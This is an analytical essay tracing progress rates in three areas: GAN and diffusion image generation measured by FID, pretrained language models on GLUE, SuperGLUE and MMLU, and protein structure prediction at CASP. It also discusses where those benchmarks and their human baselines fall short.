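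The proof that training converges assumes that training can adjust the probability of every picture directly, and *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) states the same condition. In practice, training can adjust only the networks' weights, and it often goes wrong. Early on, the generator's pictures are so bad that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, and the log(1 − D(G(z))) term becomes almost flat. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore trained the generator to raise log D(G(z)) instead. When D(G(z)) is 0.01, this gives a learning signal about 99 times as strong.

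A deeper problem is that neither network has a fixed target. Suppose one player controls x and wants x·y to be small, while the other controls y and wants it to be large. The only resting point is x = 0, y = 0. But if both players repeatedly change their number by a tenth of its slope, they circle that point and drift outwards, and after 100 moves they are about 65% farther from it than at the start. GAN training can drift in the same way, with millions of weights. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave the two networks different learning rates and proved that, under certain assumptions, training then settles at a local resting point. With a single rate, all eight of their runs of one popular design on celebrity faces diverged.

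The generator can also collapse, producing a few convincing pictures over and over. The discriminator classifies each picture separately, so the generator's pictures can pass as real without covering the full variety of the real photographs.

### Scoring pictures without an answer key

The Inception Score, introduced in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), relies on Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For each generated picture, the classifier gives a probability p(k|x) for every category k. Averaging these over all the pictures gives p(k), and

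Inception Score = exp(average over pictures of Σ p(k|x) · log(p(k|x) / p(k)))

The score is high if the classifier assigns each picture to one category with high confidence and the pictures are spread evenly across many categories. With 1,000 categories, it ranges from 1 to 1,000. A generator that could make only one perfect picture per category would score 1,000, because the formula doesn't measure variety within a category or compare the pictures with real photographs.

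Heusel and colleagues proposed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to fix the second fault. Inception converts each picture into 2,048 numbers. For the generated pictures, let m be the average of these lists and C the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Let m_w and C_w be the same for real photographs. Then

FID = ‖m − m_w‖² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

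The first term is the squared distance between the averages. The second compares the spreads, with Tr meaning the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If Inception produced only one number per picture, the formula would reduce to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For real photographs with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and generated ones with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, the score would be 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, where lower is better.

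Progress in FID can be measured in halvings, but FID is a squared distance, so it must halve twice for the distance itself to halve. The rates of improvement below can be compared with each other but not with those for photographs, speech or faces.

### The GAN record

The 2014 networks made small pictures, and their designers claimed only that the results were competitive with other methods. DCGAN, in 2015, made both networks convolutional. WGAN-GP, in 2017, changed the objective and limited how steeply the discriminator's output could change. Heusel and colleagues measured an FID, where lower is better, of 70.4 for DCGAN and 20.5 for WGAN-GP on photographs of bedrooms. Giving the two networks separate learning rates cut these to 57.5 and 9.5. Progressive GAN, also from 2017, started with tiny pictures and increased the resolution during training.

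Generating images of all 1,000 ImageNet categories was harder than generating bedrooms or faces. The scores below are for images of 128 by 128 pixels. The first four come from *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018), and the last two from *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021).

| Date | Model | Method | FID | Halvings since previous |
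|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | SN-GAN | GAN | 27.62 | |
| May 2018 | SA-GAN | GAN | 18.65 | 0.57 |
| September 2018 | BigGAN | GAN | 8.7 | 1.10 |
| Early 2019 | BigGAN-deep | GAN | 5.7 | 0.61 |
| December 2019 | LOGAN | GAN | 3.36 | 0.76 |
| May 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol | Diffusion | 2.97 | 0.18 |

SA-GAN, the self-attention GAN, let distant parts of a picture influence each other, so that a dog's front and back legs could match. DeepMind's BigGAN is usually cited for reducing FID from SA-GAN's 18.65 to 7.4. The 7.4 belongs to BigGAN-deep with the "truncation trick", which replaces unusual random inputs with more typical ones, so the pictures look better but vary less. Brock and colleagues increased the truncation until the Inception Score matched that of real photographs. SA-GAN's FID was measured without truncation, so the fair comparison is with BigGAN-deep's 5.7, also measured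 without it.

From February 2018 to December 2019, the record fell by about 1.7 halvings a year. Over the next seventeen months, it fell by 0.13 halvings a year, and that small gain came from diffusion models.

GAN progress also slowed on other tests. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, BigGAN had an FID of 14.73 in 2018 and a version of StyleGAN2 had 2.42 in 2020, a rate of 1.5 halvings a year. By January 2025 the best GAN that didn't use a pretrained ImageNet classifier was at 1.96, or 0.07 halvings a year. StyleGAN, from late 2018, specialised in faces and used a small extra network to turn the random input into settings for every layer of the generator. StyleGAN2 had an FID of 3.78 on a standard set of faces. StyleGAN3, in 2021, did no better than 3.92, though its main purpose was to stop fine details from sticking to fixed positions in the picture.

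### How much BigGAN owed to size

Brock and colleagues started from SA-GAN and changed one thing at a time, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much each change contributed. A batch is the set of pictures that training processes before each update to the weights.

| Change | FID afterwards | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN as published | 18.65 | |
| Batches eight times as large | 12.39 | 0.59 |
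| Layers 50% wider, about twice the weights | 9.54 | 0.38 |
| Three changes to design and training | 8.51 | 0.16 |

Size accounts for about 85% of BigGAN's gain over SA-GAN. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Brock and colleagues also changed SA-GAN's learning rates and trained the discriminator twice per generator step, and any benefit from these changes is included in the table's figure for batch size. BigGAN-deep then improved the score by another 0.6 halvings with a better arrangement of layers and about half as many weights. Size accounts for a little over half of the total improvement from 18.65 to 5.7.

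Much of the 2018 improvement seems to have come from a burst of spending, since each model trained on 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips. Other laboratories could not easily match that, and making the layers even wider brought no benefit on ImageNet.

Larger GANs were also less stable. Their training eventually collapsed, so the team used copies of the networks saved before the collapse. The discriminator recognised over 98% of the training photographs correctly but did no better than chance on new ones, so it had memorised the collection. A penalty on the discriminator prevented the collapse, but it cut the Inception Score by 45% at its usual strength and by 20% at the weakest setting that worked. On a collection of 292 million photographs, training stayed stable for much longer and wider layers did help. GANs may therefore have lacked data as well as being hard to train.

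### Diffusion

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training takes a photograph x₀, adds random noise ε at a randomly chosen strength t, and asks a network to estimate the noise:

noisy picture x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

error to reduce = ‖estimated noise − ε‖²

Here a_t falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost only noise). To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a little, and repeats this hundreds of times.

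Diffusion models avoid the GANs' main difficulties. The network trains toward a fixed target instead of against a second network, so training is stable. It must also learn to remove noise from every photograph in the collection, including the rare kinds. Diffusion models are slower, however, because a GAN makes an image in one pass through its network and a diffusion model may need 250 or 1,000.

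In 2020 diffusion models were still behind adversarial networks on large images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reported a very good FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, but at 256 pixels its results were only about as good as those of Progressive GAN, then nearly three years old.

A year later, Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, tuned the network's design and added classifier guidance. At every step, a separate classifier, trained on noisy pictures, indicates which small changes would make the picture look more like the wanted category, and the model shifts the picture in that direction. Stronger guidance gives more convincing but less varied pictures, much like BigGAN's truncation. The table gives FIDs on ImageNet, computed with the same code for every model.

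| Resolution | BigGAN-deep | Diffusion without guidance | Diffusion with guidance | Guidance plus a second model that enlarges the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 4.06 | 2.07 | | |
| 128 pixels | 6.02 | 5.91 | 2.97 | |
| 256 pixels | 6.95 | 10.94 | 4.59 | 3.94 |
| 512 pixels | 8.43 | 23.24 | 7.72 | 3.85 |

Diffusion models beat GANs at every resolution, but above 128 pixels they needed guidance to do so, and at 512 pixels guidance alone barely beat a GAN more than two years old. The margin was also small at 128 pixels, where the best GAN, LOGAN, had an FID score of 3.36. Dhariwal and Nichol had no copy of LOGAN to test, so they took that figure from its own paper.

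The gain in variety was clearer. Recall, the share of real photographs that resemble something the generator can produce, was 0.52 for guided diffusion and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep at 256 pixels. BigGAN-deep's ostrich images, for instance, did not include close-ups of the head. With only 25 steps, guided diffusion roughly matched BigGAN-deep's FID.

### Was there a second speed-up?

Diffusion models improved very fast. On 256-pixel images of bedrooms, the best diffusion model's FID fell from 4.89 to 1.90 in the eleven months between Ho and colleagues' paper and Dhariwal and Nichol's. That is about 1.5 halvings a year, close to the GANs' pace in 2018 and 2019. But StyleGAN had already reached 2.35 in 2018, so most of this progress went into catching up with GANs. The best FID from either method fell only from 2.35 to 1.90 in about two and a half years, or 0.13 halvings a year.

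The longest series is for ImageNet at 256 pixels. The later figures are from *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which remeasured recent models with the same code.

| Date | Model | FID | Halvings a year since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2019 | BigGAN-deep (GAN) | 6.95 | |
| May 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol (diffusion) | 3.94 | 0.36 |
| October 2024 | REPA (diffusion) | 1.42 | 0.43 |
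| October 2025 | RAE (diffusion) | 1.16 | 0.29 |

The pace of progress barely changed when researchers moved from GANs to diffusion models. After a single burst in 2018 and 2019, progress was slower and fairly even for several years, and it would have been slower still if researchers had stayed with GANs. Steady overall progress can therefore include one method levelling off while another improves.

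The FID scale may obscure a second speed-up, though. Real photographs that the generators never trained on have an FID of 1.68 at this resolution, so a perfect generator should score about the same. If that floor is subtracted, the remaining FID halved 0.54 times a year from 2019 to 2021 and about 0.9 times a year from 2021 to January 2024, when a diffusion-type model called SiT scored 2.12. This apparent acceleration is unreliable because the scores are so close to the floor. By October 2024 the calculation can't be done, because REPA's score of 1.42 is better than that of real photographs.

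### The attempted revival of GANs

In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) argued that GANs' reputation for instability had put researchers off, and that standard GAN designs still resembled DCGAN from 2015 while diffusion models had adopted modern components. Their model, R3GAN, scores each generated picture relative to a real one, using D(fake) − D(real). This in effect places a decision boundary near every real picture, so the generator can no longer succeed by moving its pictures across a single boundary. They also penalised steep gradients in the discriminator's output around both real and generated pictures.

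They tested these changes on pictures of three handwritten digits, which allow 1,000 combinations. With both penalties, an ordinary GAN produced 693 of the combinations and the relative version produced all 1,000. With a penalty on real pictures only, training failed for both. On faces, the new objective lowered FID only from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern layers then lowered it to 7.05. The new objective mattered mainly because it kept training stable enough for the modern layers to work.

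After full training, R3GAN's FID on faces was 2.75, against StyleGAN2's 3.78. On ImageNet at 64 pixels it was 2.09 with a single pass per picture, practically the same as the 2.07 of Dhariwal and Nichol's 2021 model. A small university team made these clear gains by updating an old design, so neglect probably explains part of the GANs' slowdown. But the team did not test R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 pixels, and large pictures were where GANs had been hardest to scale. Some researchers have used it for specialised work, such as generating images of embryos in *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025).

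Adversarial training has had more influence as a part of diffusion models. If a model removes a lot of noise in one step, many clean pictures are plausible, and a network trained on squared error produces their average, which is blurry. A discriminator easily classifies blurry pictures as fake, so adding one trains the model to produce a single sharp picture instead. A hybrid called DDGAN needed four passes for an FID of 3.75 on CIFAR-10, while the 2020 diffusion model needed 1,000 passes for 3.21. In 2023 Stability AI used a discriminator to make its image generator SDXL Turbo work in a single pass.

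### When the score beats real photographs

FID is computed from the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet. Some later GANs use a pretrained ImageNet classifier inside the discriminator, which can introduce the features FID measures into the generated pictures. Huang and colleagues cite *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) for the finding that this improves the score but not the ratings people give the pictures. One such GAN scores 1.68 on faces, far better than R3GAN's 2.75, but its pictures may not look much better to people.

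*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) found that people judged diffusion models to be the most realistic, which FID did not reflect. If so, the records above understate what diffusion added, and the change of method may have sped up progress more than FID shows. The paper recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels.

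Yang and colleagues went further and trained generators directly on FID, which earlier researchers had thought impractical because a reliable estimate needs tens of thousands of pictures. They computed the statistics over many recent pictures but adjusted the weights using only the latest thousand or so. Their generator reached an FID of 0.72 with a single pass per picture, less than half that of real photographs. Yet the models with the lowest FID did not make the best-looking pictures. One model's FID fell from 2.59 to 0.73 while its pictures moved farther from real photographs on a broader measure, which averages the distance over six networks.

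On that measure, real photographs score 1 by definition. REPA scored 5.45 and RAE, a year later, scored 3.26, an improvement of 0.74 halvings, compared with 0.29 on FID. Diffusion models were thus still improving quickly after FID had stopped reflecting much of the improvement. The best of Yang and colleagues' models at 256 pixels scored 1.89, although its training had targeted three of the six networks. People still preferred real photographs to the output of the best generator they were shown.

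GANs faded as a method, improving by only 0.07 halvings of FID a year on CIFAR-10 after 2020. Nobody has a record of image generation before GANs to serve as a baseline, but a slower one is hard to imagine. Progress on image generation as a task is best described as settled, at about 0.4 halvings a year from 2019 to 2024 after a peak of 1.7. Calling it settled assumes that progress before 2014 was slower still, which is likely but unmeasured. FID can't show the pace since 2024, when the best scores passed those of real photographs.

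## Language-understanding tests, 2018 to 2021

From 2018, nearly every record on language-understanding tests came from one method, called pretraining, and scores rose so fast that researchers introduced a harder test about once a year. In image generation, by contrast, researchers kept the same test and changed the method.

### Pretraining

Before 2018, researchers usually trained a separate network for each language task on examples that people had labelled. Labels are expensive, and some tasks had only a few hundred examples. Pretraining uses ordinary text, which needs no labels. Researchers hide words in the text and train a network to predict them, checking its guesses against the original. After training on billions of words this way, they adapt the network to a task with a much smaller set of labelled examples, a step called fine-tuning.

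For each gap, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, and training lowers

error = −log(probability given to the right word)

If the network gave the right word a probability of 10%, the error is 2.3, and if it gave it 80%, the error is 0.22. Predicting the word after "the keys to the cabinet" takes some grammar, and predicting the word after "the capital of Peru is" takes knowing a fact. A network that gets good at predicting the next word therefore learns a lot that is useful for other tasks.

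Three systems made the method standard in 2018. Older systems stored one fixed list of numbers per word, so "bank" had the same numbers whether it meant a riverbank or a place to keep money. ELMo computed each word's list from the whole sentence, using one network that predicted the next word and another that predicted the previous one. Other networks then took these lists as input. *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018) reported that adding ELMo cut the errors of the best existing systems by up to 20%.

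OpenAI fine-tuned the pretrained network itself in its first GPT, so each task needed only a small extra layer. GPT was a Transformer, a network that updates the numbers representing each word with a weighted mix of the numbers for other words. It processed text from left to right, so each word could draw only on the words before it.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, October 2018) introduced a Google network that used the context on both sides of a word. Predicting the next word would have been trivial for such a network, because its input would have included that word. The team therefore hid 15% of the words in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained BERT to fill them in. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's cloud machines.

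BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, the main collection of language tasks, where GPT had scored 72.8. A small BERT, the same size as GPT, achieved about two thirds of that gain, and tripling the number of weights added the rest. The small BERT was also trained on more text than GPT, so reading in both directions doesn't explain all of its lead. But when Devlin and colleagues pretrained a left-to-right version on the same text, it scored 77.8 on a question-answering test, compared with 87.9 for the version that read in both directions.

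### How long each test lasted

| Test | Launch | Best score at launch | Human score | When a system passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | June 2016 | 51.0 | 86.8, later 91.2 | By late 2018 |
| GLUE | April 2018 | 70.0 | 87.1 | 6 June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | Early January 2021 |

SQuAD has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of the passage. The score in the table, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "Denver Colorado" and the system picks "Denver", it gets an F1 of 67%, because its one word is right but it found only half of the answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reported 51.0 for its own fairly simple model. By November 2016 the best published model had 77.8, according to *NewsQA* (2016). *NewsQA* also remeasured the human score by a different method and got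 80.7. People scored from 80.7 to 91.2 on SQuAD, depending on who measured them and how.

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human score for exact matches on SQuAD. By the end of that year, a system that didn't use BERT had an F1 of 91.7, also above the human figure, and BERT had 93.2. The best scores were already improving fast before BERT. Measured as distance from 100, errors halved about 0.7 times a year from late 2016 to late 2018, and BERT then added 0.29 halvings in one step. A second version of SQuAD, which includes questions the passage doesn't answer, left more room for improvement. On that version, BERT raised the best score from 78.0 to 83.1, while people scored 89.5.

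GLUE averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing. In *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) reported a best score of 70.0, from a system that used ELMo. The test had no overall human score until May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman measured one in *Human vs. Muppet*. They showed each paid worker 20 examples of a task and took the majority vote of five workers, which gave 87.1. The best system had scored 83.9 as of 24 May, and Microsoft passed the human score on 6 June with 87.6.

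Much of that last rise came from one small task, WNLI, in which a system has to work out who or what a pronoun refers to. For a year, no system had beaten the 65.1% that comes from always giving the most common answer. Then several teams found a way to generate extra training examples, and by July the best accuracy was 90.4%. That gain adds 2.8 points to a nine-task average, well over half of the record's rise from 83.9 to 88.4 between late May and early July. It amounts to about 37 more correct answers on a test set of 146 items.

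The same group then designed a harder replacement. For *SuperGLUE* (2019), Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues collected about 30 proposed tasks, tested BERT and people on them, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or too hard for people without long training. On the eight remaining tasks, BERT scored nearly 20 points below people, a gap the team expected to be challenging to close. In January 2021 Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human score by 0.1 points, according to Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021). VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance* reported that a Google system had also passed it by then. The *DeBERTa* paper (2020) cautions that the model was "by no means" at human level in understanding language.

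### Why the scores ran out of room

One pretrained network could raise the score on every task, and Google had released BERT for anyone to fine-tune. Larger networks also scored higher. On one GLUE task, Devlin and colleagues got 77.9% with a 3-layer network and 86.6% with a 24-layer one. Google's T5, with 11 billion weights, later raised the GLUE record to 89.7, although *State-of-the-art Results on GLUE Benchmark* lists a model with 356 million weights that scored 89.9.

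The tests could also measure little above ordinary human performance. SuperGLUE's designers wanted tasks that a program could score and that most college-educated English speakers could do without special knowledge. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that the field nevertheless came to treat GLUE and SuperGLUE as general markers of progress.

The human scores were also easy to beat because twenty examples don't teach a person the quirks of a data set. On the Quora task, BERT had 364,000 training pairs and beat the workers by over 12 points of F1, and Nangia and Bowman themselves found it hard to write instructions that matched the official labels. When they kept only the examples on which all five workers agreed, the human GLUE score rose to 93.7 and BERT's lead on the Quora task shrank to about 4 points of F1. Since even unanimous workers fell short of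 a perfect score, GLUE's ceiling may well be in the mid-90s. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes SuperGLUE's human scores as unreliable too.

### General skill and shortcuts

Some of the progress came from patterns in the data that had little to do with understanding. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed this for inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that networks used the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. In the training data for MNLI, the largest inference task in GLUE, 2,158 examples supported this shortcut and only 261 contradicted it.

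The team generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from 30 patterns. The shortcut gives the right answer for half of the patterns and the wrong answer for the rest, for example by treating "The judge called the lawyer" as implying "The lawyer called the judge". BERT scored about 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On the new pairs it got 98% right where the shortcut works and about 12% right where it fails, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Three networks without pretraining got between 1% and 6% right where the shortcut fails, so BERT relied on it a little less than they did. Linguists got 97% of a sample of the new pairs right. Paid workers got 76% right, but they did equally well on both kinds of pair, which suggests that people's mistakes have other causes.

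The researchers then added 30,000 similar pairs to the training data, about 8% more, and BERT did very well on the new test while its score on the ordinary test barely changed. I read this as evidence that BERT had learned most of the necessary grammar in pretraining, and that the original training data didn't require BERT to use it. But when the researchers left some patterns out of the added data, BERT got some of them right and failed completely on others.

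Nangia and Bowman fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, and it scored 68.5 on GLUE. With 1,000 examples it scored 70.7, slightly above the 70.0 of the best system at launch, which had used all the training data. A network fine-tuned on so few examples has little chance to learn the quirks of each data set, so most of BERT's score probably reflects general skill learned in pretraining.

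GLUE also included a set of hand-written sentence pairs that tested logic and grammar, scored from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. The best system's score on this set rose from 0.28 at launch to 0.42 in mid-2019, while experts scored 0.80. By then, systems had overtaken ordinary people on the main test. These results suggest that real progress was large but much smaller than the main test score implied.

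### From GLUE to MMLU

By January 2021 DeBERTa had also raised the GLUE record to 90.8, according to a Microsoft announcement reposted by Gilbane. GLUE errors, counted in the same way as SQuAD's, had halved 1.1 times a year up to June 2019 but only 0.3 times a year after that. On SuperGLUE, errors halved about 0.9 times a year over almost the same later period. That figure somewhat overstates the pace because it is measured from a plain BERT, but the slowdown on GLUE was probably due more to the test itself than to slower progress in language models.

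Meanwhile OpenAI had scaled up the method. GPT-3, which it described in mid-2020, has 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the large BERT. OpenAI put instructions and worked examples in front of each question rather than fine-tuning the network for each task. With 32 examples per task, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, about the same as the fine-tuned BERT of 2019. It didn't beat the record on that test, but it was new for one network to attempt all the tasks without further training.

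*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a test better suited to such models. It has four-way multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects across the humanities, social sciences and hard sciences, so guessing gives about 25%. High scores on the older tests did not carry over to MMLU. *UL2* (2022) reported that a version of T5 scored 27.5% without task-specific training. The scores in this table are the developers' own, except for GPT-3's, which comes from the MMLU paper.

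| Date | Model | MMLU score | Halvings of the error a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 43.9% | |
| December 2021 | Gopher (DeepMind) | 60.0% | 0.4 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 86.4% | 1.2 |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google) | 90.0% | 0.6 |

Google announced Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts, whose score was 89.8%. This came a little over three years after the test's launch, so the test had lasted longer than GLUE or SuperGLUE. The last gain in the table is doubtful, because Google had Gemini work through each question 32 times and combined the answers. With the usual method it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4. Researchers who rechecked the questions in 2024 also judged about one in fifteen faulty, so a model with 90% may have had only a few real errors left. The scores don't show whether the slower pace after March 2023 was a true slowdown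 or an effect of the faulty questions.

The test scores don't show what followed this apparent acceleration. GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU each stopped separating the best systems within a few years, and scores on each new test started low again, on a different scale. GLUE also has no record from before 2018, so there is no good baseline for measuring how much pretraining sped up progress. Combining the tests into one series would require models that were run on several of them under the same conditions, and fine-tuned scores aren't comparable with prompted ones.

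### A precedent, or the start of the present wave?

As in the ImageNet episode, a new way of training networks spread through nearly all the leading entries within about a year, larger networks brought further gains, and the claims of human parity concerned narrow tests with weak human baselines.

Models descended from AlexNet took on more kinds of image work, but each kind needed its own training. Pretrained language models took on new tasks with less and less extra training, until a written request was enough. ChatGPT and Claude use the same basic method as the first GPT, with far more computation and further training on top. A forecaster who counts 2018 as a past acceleration that "turned out well" is therefore partly using current progress to predict itself. This case should count for less than the others in estimating how long the current pace will last. It is more useful as a warning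 about measurement, because scores approached the tests' maximum while the underlying method was still improving.

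## Protein structure prediction, 2018 to 2026

Scores in protein structure prediction levelled off because the predictions had become about as accurate as the laboratory measurements they were compared with, whereas scores on the language tests reached their limits while models were still far from understanding language. DeepMind made most of the final gains in protein structure prediction, in 2018 and 2020. Progress on harder versions of the problem has been slower since.

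### A blind contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 kinds, that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is cheap to read from DNA, but finding the shape usually means growing a crystal of the protein and analysing how it scatters X-rays, which can be slow and expensive. Structure prediction means computing the shape from the order of the amino acids.

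Since 1994, researchers have tested their methods every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Experimenters give the organisers unpublished structures. The organisers release only the amino-acid sequences, and groups have up to three weeks to submit predicted structures. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who made them. Nobody can train on the answers, but each round uses new proteins, so some rounds are harder than others.

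The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The scoring program lays the predicted shape over the real one and counts how many amino acids lie close to their true positions:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P2 the percentage within 2, and so on. Neighbouring amino acids in the chain sit about 3.8 ångströms apart. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 90 and 98, the score is 82. According to *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019), a random shape scores 20 to 30, a score above about 50 means the overall fold is right, and one above about 75 means many atomic details are right as well.

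### The record on the hardest proteins

Proteins with a known relative are easier to predict, because a program can start from the relative's shape. The hardest targets have no recognisable relative. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives the best scores on these targets from 2016 on. The last column gives a related measure from Kryshtafovych and colleagues. The best group predicted which pairs of amino acids were touching, and the column shows the share of its most confident predictions that were correct.

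| Round | Best score, hardest targets | Touching pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2012 | almost flat | about 20% |
| 2014 | slightly up | slightly up |
| 2016 | about 40 | 47% |
| 2018 | just under 60 | 70% |
| 2020 | 87.0 | |

The error, measured as the score's distance from 100, halved about 0.3 times a year from 2016 to 2018 and 0.8 times a year from 2018 to 2020. If experimental uncertainty makes the last five points unreachable, the rate for 2018 to 2020 is 1.1. Target difficulty doesn't explain the faster improvement, because the organisers found the hardest targets about equally hard from 2014 to 2018, and the 2020 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds.

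DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, with AlphaFold. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a researcher in the field who also competed that year, estimated the advance in a widely read blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), as "two CASPs in one (really ~1.8x)", meaning 1.8 times the average gain per round between 2012 and 2016. He told readers to treat the figure with great caution because the baseline was so short.

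Almost all of the gain between 2012 and 2016 came in the second of the two rounds, so the baseline average was about half of the 2016 gain. AlQuraishi noted that AlphaFold's gain was about as large in points as the one from 2014 to 2016, which produced few if any headlines. AlphaFold therefore kept up the fast pace academic groups had set in 2016, though both gains were very large compared with the ten flat years before 2012.

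### From the first AlphaFold to the second

The academic groups' gains in 2016 relied on evolutionary data. Related proteins in different species have nearly the same shape but different amino acids. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often requires a change in the other, so the two positions tend to vary together. A program can line up thousands of related sequences, find the positions that vary together and guess that they touch. Early versions made many false guesses, because if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also vary together even if they don't touch. Statistical methods that considered all the pairs at once removed much of this error. By 2018 several groups were also using deep residual networks, borrowed from image recognition, and treating the table of touching pairs as an image.

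The first AlphaFold predicted more than whether two amino acids touched. For each pair, its network gave a probability to every range of distances. The program turned these into an energy that it could lower:

energy = sum over all pairs of −log(P / P_ref)

P is the probability the network gives to the pair's distance in the current shape, and P_ref is the probability of that distance when the particular amino acids are ignored. If P_ref is 10%, a distance contributes −1.8 when P is 60% and +1.6 when P is 2%. The program added some standard physics terms and adjusted the shape step by step until the energy stopped falling. DeepMind had tried more elaborate searches and found halfway through the contest that this simple one was enough.

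One weakness of this approach is that the network's training didn't check whether the distances it predicted could exist together. For example, it could predict that points A and B were 3 ångströms apart, B and C 3 apart, and A and C 10 apart, which is impossible in any shape.

AlphaFold 2, the 2020 system, was trained by comparing its final predicted shape with the real one and using the error to adjust every weight in the network, so it had to learn to produce consistent shapes. It worked from the related sequences themselves instead of a summary of which pairs of positions varied together. It alternated between the sequences and its current estimate of the distances between positions, using each to improve the other, and could learn to ignore sequences that didn't help. This made it much less dependent on having thousands of related sequences. The last stage moved the parts of the protein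 directly in three dimensions and treated a shape the same way regardless of its orientation.

Training used about 128 of Google's TPU chips for several weeks, which is a lot for a university but not surprising for a problem of this kind. The leap therefore probably came more from the model's design than from a sudden increase in spending, unlike much of BigGAN's gain in image generation.

### The 2020 result

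AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT of 92.4 across all targets. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had done so for about a third.

In his 2018 post, AlQuraishi thought a mean score of about 85 might be possible in four years if the trend held, and he privately expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi (2020) withdrew the forecast and wrote that he had never expected to see such a rapid scientific advance. He objected to calling AlphaFold 2's result the field's "ImageNet moment" because he considered the 2012 advance incremental by comparison. He agreed with the organisers' declaration that the problem was solved for single protein chains, but noted that AlphaFold 2 didn't predict, for instance, complexes of several chains or the process by which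 a protein folds.

### Single proteins reach the limit

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, compared the best predictions for single proteins in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Accuracy rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, although DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. The number of predictions within 1 ångström of the experimentally determined structure, a stricter measure, did not grow either.

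The organisers think most predictions now agree with experiment as closely as experimental uncertainty allows. Labelling mistakes limited the scores models could reach on ImageNet, and here the limit is measurement error in the experimental structures. Predictions are sometimes accurate enough to help correct those structures, and in 2024 an assessor used them to suggest improvements to three.

The least accurate predictions still have some room to improve. In 2024 the best prediction scored below 90 for 21 of the 54 units assessed, and 18 of those 21 came from proteins with 500 or more amino acids. Recent gains have come mostly from fewer bad predictions. Still, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* reports that at least one group predicted the overall fold correctly for each protein.

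Structure prediction for single proteins was improving at its fastest when scores came close to the benchmark's maximum, so nobody can say how long that pace would have lasted.

### Complexes, RNA and drugs

Most proteins work with others, so the natural next task was to predict how several chains fit together. AlQuraishi predicted in 2020 that this would be easier than the step DeepMind had just taken. In 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold-Multimer, a version for complexes, and other groups built it into their own systems for the 2022 round. According to Proteopedia's *Theoretical models*, the success rate on complexes rose from 31% in 2020 to 90% in 2022. The failure rate fell from 69% to 10%, or 1.4 halvings a year, a faster rate than any in the single-protein record. Success rates can exaggerate a gain, though, because many predictions may cross the pass mark at once.

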